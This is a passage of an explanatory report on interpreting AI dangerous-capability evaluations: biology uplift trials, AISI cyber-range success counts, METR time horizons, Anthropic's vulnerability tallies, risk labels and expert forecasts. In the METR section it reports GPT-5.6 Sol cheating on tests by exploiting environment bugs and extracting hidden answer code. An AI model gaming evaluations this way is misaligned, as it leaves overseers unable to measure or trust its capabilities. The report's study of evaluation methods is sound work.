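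The paper reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" overall, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. It labels this an odds-ratio interval and also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. These figures agree if 4.16 is an odds ratio, which would raise 5% to about 18%. Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. At the same starting rate, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracy of about 12% and 27%, or 2.4 and 5.3 times the original. Even the low end is a large improvement, and unlike the laboratory result, this effect is clearly distinguishable from zero.

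The choice of measure can change which benchmark result looks most worrying. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On a related test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The second gain is larger in percentage points (31 against 23) but smaller as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4).

The novices with models also beat the virologists' 22.2% on the VCT. The comparison was not quite even, because the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question and the virologists had at most half an hour.

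The results on the question-and-answer benchmarks, including the VCT, all come from just the ten people in the first group, and usually only two of them attempted each question. Most of those working on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour. Some participants in the study had experience of evaluating language models, so they may have been better than an average beginner at getting answers out of a model. Participants inevitably knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

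The one exception to the pattern was the longest task, a virology planning exercise of up to 13 hours. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help because everyone had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If they are right, much of the help models give on such tasks is in finding the right source, and people who already have it gain less.

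### Why the laboratory number is smaller

A written test grades only the answers, so a novice who copies a correct one from a model gets full marks without understanding it. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

After getting an answer, someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure, notice when it goes wrong and decide what to do next. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them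 became more convinced that models would have helped.

Bad advice also causes bigger setbacks in a laboratory. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The group with models asked for supplies sooner than the internet group, but didn't ask for the correct ones any sooner. An expert might have spotted the errors, but a beginner often discovers them only when the experiment fails. About 16% of the model group eventually completed this task, compared with 18% of the internet group.

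This matters because the task was part of the core sequence. If a model helped with every stage of a project, the gains would multiply, so a modest uplift at each stage could become a large one overall. But success would still be rare if the model did not help with one hard stage. Written tests that score each question separately cannot show such a bottleneck.

Some of the gap is statistical rather than biological. The novices in the written study started from about 5%, so a much higher ratio was possible. On the cell-culture task, where the laboratory evidence is clearest, the ratio could not exceed 1.8. The harder laboratory tasks allowed a high ratio, but too few people succeeded for the trial to measure it precisely.

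The laboratory participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, even though much of what goes wrong in a laboratory is visible. Better training might have produced more uplift. But the people who used models most were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone doesn't seem to have helped. Hong and colleagues can't say how much of the gap comes from benchmarks overstating what novices can do and how much from their trial understating what practised users could do.

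The figures 4.16 and 1.42 therefore measure different things. The first comes from the written study, which measured how well a novice with a model can solve problems on paper. Zhang and colleagues call the step from there to the laboratory an urgent open question. For a threat model in which a novice has to do the practical work, the laboratory figure of 1.42 is more relevant, though it is much less precise.

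### Developers' trials of plans and protocols

AI companies have mostly measured uplift by asking people to write plans, which experts then grade. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), an early example, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some participants had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a research version with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant.

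These effect sizes are differences between average marks, so they can't be compared with a risk ratio. A rise of 0.88 points could mean that every plan improved slightly or that a few improved a lot, and only the second would be likely to produce a dangerous plan. People who already knew the subject seemed to gain more than beginners, which fits the later finding that beginners struggle to tell good advice from bad.

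Anthropic also used people with only internet access as the comparison group in its trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

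The average for a group of that size is very imprecise. In a group of ten, one unusually able person who scores 50 points above a typical member raises the average by five points. The marks also don't show whether a plan would work. Anthropic said in March 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4, that even the best plan from its trials contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice.

Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. It had concluded from its biological tests as a whole that it could not rule out the level of uplift for which its own policy requires those safeguards (*System card*, 2025). A reader who saw only the label "Level 3" might think Anthropic had found that the model could get a novice all the way to a weapon.

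Later trials tested people with doctorates in biology instead of novices, and laboratory protocols instead of acquisition plans. In the virology trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, people with the model reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two trials, a virology protocol trial and a "catastrophic biology scenario" trial. Biologists with Mythos Preview reportedly averaged 0.64 of the available marks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7.

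On those figures the ratio fell from the older model to the newer one, but the error counts suggest that the newer model is no less dangerous. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card's chapter on these tests, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol written with Mythos Preview, against 5.6 with Opus 4.5. A ratio of scores also depends on how well the comparison group did, so it can fall even when people produce better work with the newer model.

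The same summary reports 6.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6, which might have been expected to do better than Opus 4.5 because it is newer. The groups were small, so this may be chance, which is also a reason not to read much into the improvement for Mythos Preview.

None of the participants produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophe trial, the graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Scores can improve without any project succeeding, because a score rises gradually while a project either works or doesn't. If a single critical failure is enough to stop a project, cutting the number of critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3 still leaves it unworkable, but one or two more cuts of the same size might let it succeed. The count of critical failures is probably the most informative number in these trials because it shows how far a project is from working,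 which neither a ratio of 1.7 nor a verdict of "unlikely to succeed" does.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons, a level it labels CB-1, but not as having reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

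MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, urged Anthropic to run more of its tests with human participants. It noted that Anthropic already accepts that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The company's assessment therefore depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work considerably. The Active Site trial can't answer that question, because all its participants were beginners.

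## What do success counts and task lengths mean in cyber and autonomy tests?

In tests of how well a model can break into computers or work by itself for long periods, the model usually does the whole task alone, so there is no comparison group of people working without it. Testers set a task whose completion can be checked and record whether the model completed it. They may publish a success count, or a task length calculated from many such results. In 2026 Anthropic also publicised the total number of software flaws its model had found.

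### Three attempts out of ten

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully control, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

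Ten attempts are too few to establish this apparent doubling. The formula that gave o3's margin of error on the VCT works badly with so few attempts. After ten failures, it would give a margin of zero, as if success were impossible. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead. For a success rate p in n attempts, it runs between the two values of (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%.

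Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so testing the difference directly is better. If both versions had the same chance of success, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The newer version would have needed nine successes in ten attempts to pass the usual 5% threshold. Even the gap between the April version and the older Claude Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten attempts, could easily be due to chance on this measure alone.

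The newer version may well still be better. It finished AISI's other simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A count of completions also leaves out partial progress, which is informative. In the April test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

Counting only full completions can also make a small improvement look large. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but any long chain of them still magnifies small gains.

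A single completion proves that the model can do the task. For an attacker who can keep trying, the exact rate may not matter much: at 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%, and even at 11% it is 69%. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as in AISI's simulation, where the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI also notes that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model started with access to it. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

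Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) the model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt and expects that a larger allowance would have produced better results.

### A task measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, reports a model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

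To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β), where β sets how steeply the chance falls and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

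The curve can be fairly flat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would complete about 74% of two-hour tasks and, if the curve holds that far, about a third of tasks that take a person 40 hours. The 12-hour horizon is therefore not a cutoff between tasks the model can and can't do. The 80% horizon would matter more to someone who has only one attempt, while a 50% chance may be enough for someone who can check the result and try again.

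Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

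### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

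| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

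METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and the highest was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

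### How the choice of tasks moves the horizon

The same model's estimated time horizon can change with the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The human times are another source of error. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is more dependable than any single horizon because an error that multiplies all the horizons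 by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

AISI reports time horizons for cyber tasks with the conditions that apply to them. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model uses no more than 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, the leading models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

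Testers have responded with longer and messier tasks. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did much better on tasks that software can check.

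Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he argues that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work than people would expect from METR's chart. His evidence counts against reading "12 hours" as 12 hours of anybody's job, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because it concerns a different kind of work.

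### Thousands of flaws that nobody can describe

Anthropic's best-known number for Mythos Preview is a count of vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, in real software. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Developers had not yet patched over 99% of the flaws it had found, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore reported a total in place of the details, but it also published cryptographic commitments that let outsiders check later disclosures against what it held at the time.

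By then, Anthropic's contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that "if these results hold" for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" relied on just 198 reviews.

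Anthropic had sorted the reports itself and sent the most severe ones for review, so they weren't a random sample. This was a bigger problem than the small sample size, since 198 randomly chosen reports would have given the 89% a margin of error of about four points. Agreement on severity also doesn't show how often the model raised a false alarm. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this point, complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel", and called for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures.

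Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gave some of the missing figures. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, as high or critical. Anthropic applied this percentage to all 6,202 and projected "nearly 3,900" serious flaws. Reviewers had confirmed just over a quarter of that total, and the other 2,800 or so were extrapolated. The model's severity ratings were also less accurate than the April sample suggested, since reviewers rated only 69% of the 1,587 real flaws high or critical.

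Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gave the May counts for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) published newer counts on a public dashboard. The November column includes findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
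| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sends many reports straight to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that flaws "judged real" include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In November the company lowered three of its totals after learning that many reported flaws duplicated its own findings.

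Critics focused on the bottom row. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May: most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, some patches appear without any announcement, and volunteers already had more reports than they could handle. The number of patches later rose from 97 to 629, which fits that explanation, but most of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

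Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, challenged Claude's severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. He doesn't dispute that such models are valuable for finding flaws, but his figures suggest that the headline was less reliable in calling the flaws critical than in calling them vulnerabilities.

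Even a fully verified total would not show how a model compares with others. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Comparisons with rival models are less favourable. In a review of the public evidence, Epoch AI noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's simulated network.

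### How these units compare with ranks and effect sizes

A total is probably the easiest of these numbers to picture, followed by a success count. Readers can picture three complete takeovers of a network in ten attempts without knowing statistics, though they may wrongly assume the network was defended. A rank against experts is a little harder to interpret because readers need to know who the experts were. Hours are familiar, but readers can misunderstand them in a time horizon, where they measure how long the task takes a human and the AI has only a 50% chance of success. Odds ratios are even harder to understand than time horizons.

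Time horizons depend most on the design of the test. Treating cheating differently changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at least 24-fold, and requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cuts Opus 4.6's tenfold. By contrast, the two human baselines for virology questions, 22% and 40%, differ by less than a factor of two. Effect sizes depend somewhat less on test design because both groups in a trial do the same tasks, although an unusually easy or hard test can still distort the ratio. Success counts depend heavily on what the testers simulate, and AISI is now building networks with active defences to see how much difference the defences make.

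The vulnerability total depends mainly on what Anthropic chooses to count, since there are 60 candidates for every patch. But each candidate concerns a particular piece of software, whose maintainers can eventually confirm or reject it.

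## Can readers judge severity from these numbers?

Readers who understand that an AI system took over a network in three of ten attempts may still not know how worried to be. To judge severity, they have to estimate the likely harm from a category label, a performance number or both. Psychologists have tested how people interpret words, numbers and combinations of the two, but mostly in climate forecasts, health care and shopping, so applying their results to AI requires some inference.

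### Readers disagree about words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

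A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among people who saw no ranges in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale, so readers took extreme probabilities to be less extreme than the scientists had intended. People's attitudes to climate change didn't explain the differences.

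Access to the definitions helped only a little. Printing the ranges beside the words in the sentences helped more. The share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% but was still 41%, and the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell to 17%.

Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern beyond Illinois, in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). According to Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net, 27% of readers understood the probability words as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numerical ranges. Budescu suggested to them that readers' own views of how likely the events were may have influenced their interpretations. People who already fear AI risk, or think it is hype, may likewise let that view affect how they read a warning about a model.

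*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, recommended always printing a numerical range beside each probability word and redefining the words to fit ordinary usage. In the Australian and British samples, definitions based on how Americans use the words would have matched about 40% of readers' estimates, compared with 26% for the official definitions.

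Many organisations still prefer words to numbers. *Verbal probabilities*, a paper on the same problem, explains that they want to express vagueness and avoid an "illusion of rigor". This is a reasonable defence of category labels too, since a vague word can reflect vague evidence better than an exact figure. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower estimates, so readers take precision as a sign of knowledge. The 94% for o3 probably comes from a few dozen virologists, but it looks as exact as a figure from thousands. Even so, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concludes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that the research consistently criticises using words alone.

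### Why a lone figure is hard to judge

Readers may also give a number too little weight when they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for an imaginary second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller one. The difference between these separate offers could have been chance, but the reversal between the two ways of presenting the dictionaries was statistically significant.

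Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Without a comparison, people rely on the feature they can judge. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

Another of Hsee's experiments suggests that people can use an unfamiliar figure if they are told its usual range. He asked 202 students to price CD players that differed in sound distortion (0.003% or 0.01%, where lower is better) and in how many discs they held. Students who saw a single player offered more for the one with the larger capacity. Hsee told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, and they offered more for the player with better sound, whether they saw one player or both. On average, these students still said they understood distortion less well than disc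 capacity.

A news report about a new model often gives only one score. A reader who sees that o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT can't tell whether this is high, and may rely instead on something easier to judge, such as the word "bioweapon" or the company's reputation. Reporting that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists solves part of the problem, because readers can then compare its ability to answer the questions with that of experts. But to judge danger, they would also need to know which scores go with which levels of harm, and they can't learn that from the ranking.

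A comparison can also influence readers too much. *“R” you getting this?*, an article on how the public understands the reproduction numbers of infectious diseases, notes that people judge their own risk more easily when they know the average person's risk. But telling them whether they are above or below average can distort their attitudes to treatment. Describing an AI as "above the human expert" might have a similar effect, whatever the test measures.

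Researchers have also tried telling people directly what a number means. In *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2008) asked whether this would help patients use health-care figures. The journal version (2009) reports four experiments in which varied groups of adults saw quality-of-care figures on a graph. Some participants also saw boundary lines and labels that showed which values were good or bad. With these additions, people used the figures more in their judgements, and those less comfortable with numbers relied less on moods unrelated to the decision.

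Labels can therefore make numbers more useful, but whoever chooses the labels can influence how readers react to the numbers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, also describes a study in which calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed how people reacted to it. If an AI company writes "High" beside a score, readers will probably give the score more weight. Whether they should depends on how the company decided the score was high.

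### What stands behind "High", "Critical" and "CB-1"

The labels come from frameworks that AI developers publish to set out which capabilities call for extra safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collected the definitions in force in May 2025, and the table shortens five of them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer and label | What the model can do | Stated comparison |
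|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with a basic technical background "meaningful" help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process without a human | None |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "Significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
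| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "Substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give an expert "meaningful uplift" towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person | None |

None of these definitions contains a score, a percentile or a risk ratio. Apart from the years, the only figure is in Anthropic's CBRN-3, which assumes that an attacker has up to one year. The Forum acknowledges that the ambiguity of "significant" leaves developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable, which makes their decisions harder to compare. Readers of an IPCC report can look up what "very likely" means, but readers of a model report who look up the description of "High" still have to guess how much help counts as "meaningful".

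The same label can also mean different things at different companies. A model that made it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon would be "Critical" by Microsoft's definition. It would meet OpenAI's definition only if it also helped experts with novel threats or could do the whole job alone.

Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. If a company uses the tools of 2021, a model's rating doesn't fall just because other models have become equally helpful. The Forum adds that a fixed year may become too rigid as conditions change. Amazon's definition instead uses other publicly available research and tools, so a very capable model could still give little uplift by that measure.

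By June 2026, Anthropic was using the labels CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Outside readers can compare the trial results Anthropic publishes, such as the number of critical failures in a protocol, but they can't use them to work out which label a model should have.

Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests of Claude Opus 4. In its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, an uplift of at least five times would have indicated significant additional risk. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI could not find out where this figure came from. They also pointed out that the group with only the internet was supposed to score 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. That is impossible if the maximum is 100%, but Anthropic didn't state the maximum.

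According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Opus 4's result was below the threshold. Anthropic still released the model under its stricter safeguards, so a result below that threshold didn't determine the label. This is consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's advice that developers combine several kinds of evidence, though the Forum says nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

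The Forum also explains why developers define labels by capability instead of risk. A risk threshold would state how likely or severe a harm has to be before it becomes unacceptable. This would be closer to what the public wants to know, but developers can't yet estimate such risks reliably. Capabilities are easier to test, and developers use the resulting labels mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. A "High" label therefore means that a company thinks a model needs more protection, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack.

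### From capability to expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm that would result over many repetitions of the same situation. A simple way to write it for one year is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm if it succeeds

Performance numbers help readers judge mainly an attack's chance of success, and usually only part of it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from someone's intention through planning, production and testing to release. An attack has to get through every stage, and a model may help with only some of them.

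Suppose an attempt has to overcome four independent obstacles, and the chances of getting past them are 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The chance of overall success is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A model that raises the last chance from 5% to 25% makes success five times as likely, at one in 400. A model that removes the first obstacle only doubles the chance of success. If the second or third obstacle were impossible to overcome, neither model would make any difference. These percentages are invented, but they show why the same uplift can matter a great deal in one threat model and not at all in another.

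The number of attempts is just as uncertain. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If AI raised that number to 300,000, the danger would depend on how many of the newcomers wanted to hurt people, which no test of a model can measure. The number of attempts might also rise simply because people believed models had made success more likely.

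Safeguards can change the risk even when the capability stays the same. Tests often use a model without the safeguards in its public version, so an attacker may get less help than the score suggests. A supplier may also refuse to sell the attacker what he needs. The average harm also depends on things like how quickly the authorities detect an outbreak.

### Forecasts that connect scores with risk

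For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to put a probability on the outcome of this whole chain. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that models had reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

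The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when experts supposed that a model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. It rose by a similar amount for some of the 13 capabilities in the survey, and the generalists' answers resembled the experts'. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at a constant yearly rate of 0.3% and 14% at 1.5%. Expected deaths would be at least 300 a year at the lower rate and at least 1,500 at the higher one.

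Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio compared models with teams of virologists, they found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. This result suggests that o3 can match virologists who consult one another, which addresses the objection that the 94% figure compares it with virologists working alone.

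The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts answered a conditional question about a development that most of them thought was years away. If they imagined it happening by early 2026, they may also have imagined faster AI progress overall and other dangerous abilities arriving at the same time. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could reflect those other abilities rather than the help a troubleshooting model gives an attacker.

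When experts in the study assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if they also assumed that companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. In these forecasts, the two policies removed about nine tenths of the added risk without changing what non-experts could do with AI, so a performance number would be the same in both cases.

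### When forecasters could check their predictions

The institute's next study included a prediction that respondents could check within months. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

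The median respondent predicted that 12% of the novices without models and 27% of those with models would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists made the largest errors, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but expertise in virology didn't guarantee accurate predictions of what novices could do.

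Experts in the earlier study made almost the opposite error, expecting models to take years longer to match a team of virologists than they did. The two studies used different samples, so they don't show that the same people were wrong both times. But together they suggest that specialists can underestimate how quickly models' scores will rise and overestimate how much the models will help beginners. An ordinary reader who tries to infer that help from the scores is unlikely to do better.

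Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. This survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, so the earlier conditional forecast implied an answer closer to 1.5%. The new respondents may not have heard about o3's result, or it may have seemed less alarming once it had happened. Either way, the answers don't suggest that informed people thought passing that benchmark had multiplied the risk by five.

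The respondents' estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. People who disagree this much about the baseline risk will draw very different conclusions from the same performance number.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 26 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. A forecaster who thinks most of the danger comes from more skilled people could reasonably make no change, because the trial concerned beginners. The measured outcome also included accidental releases.

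### How much of the risk depends on novices?

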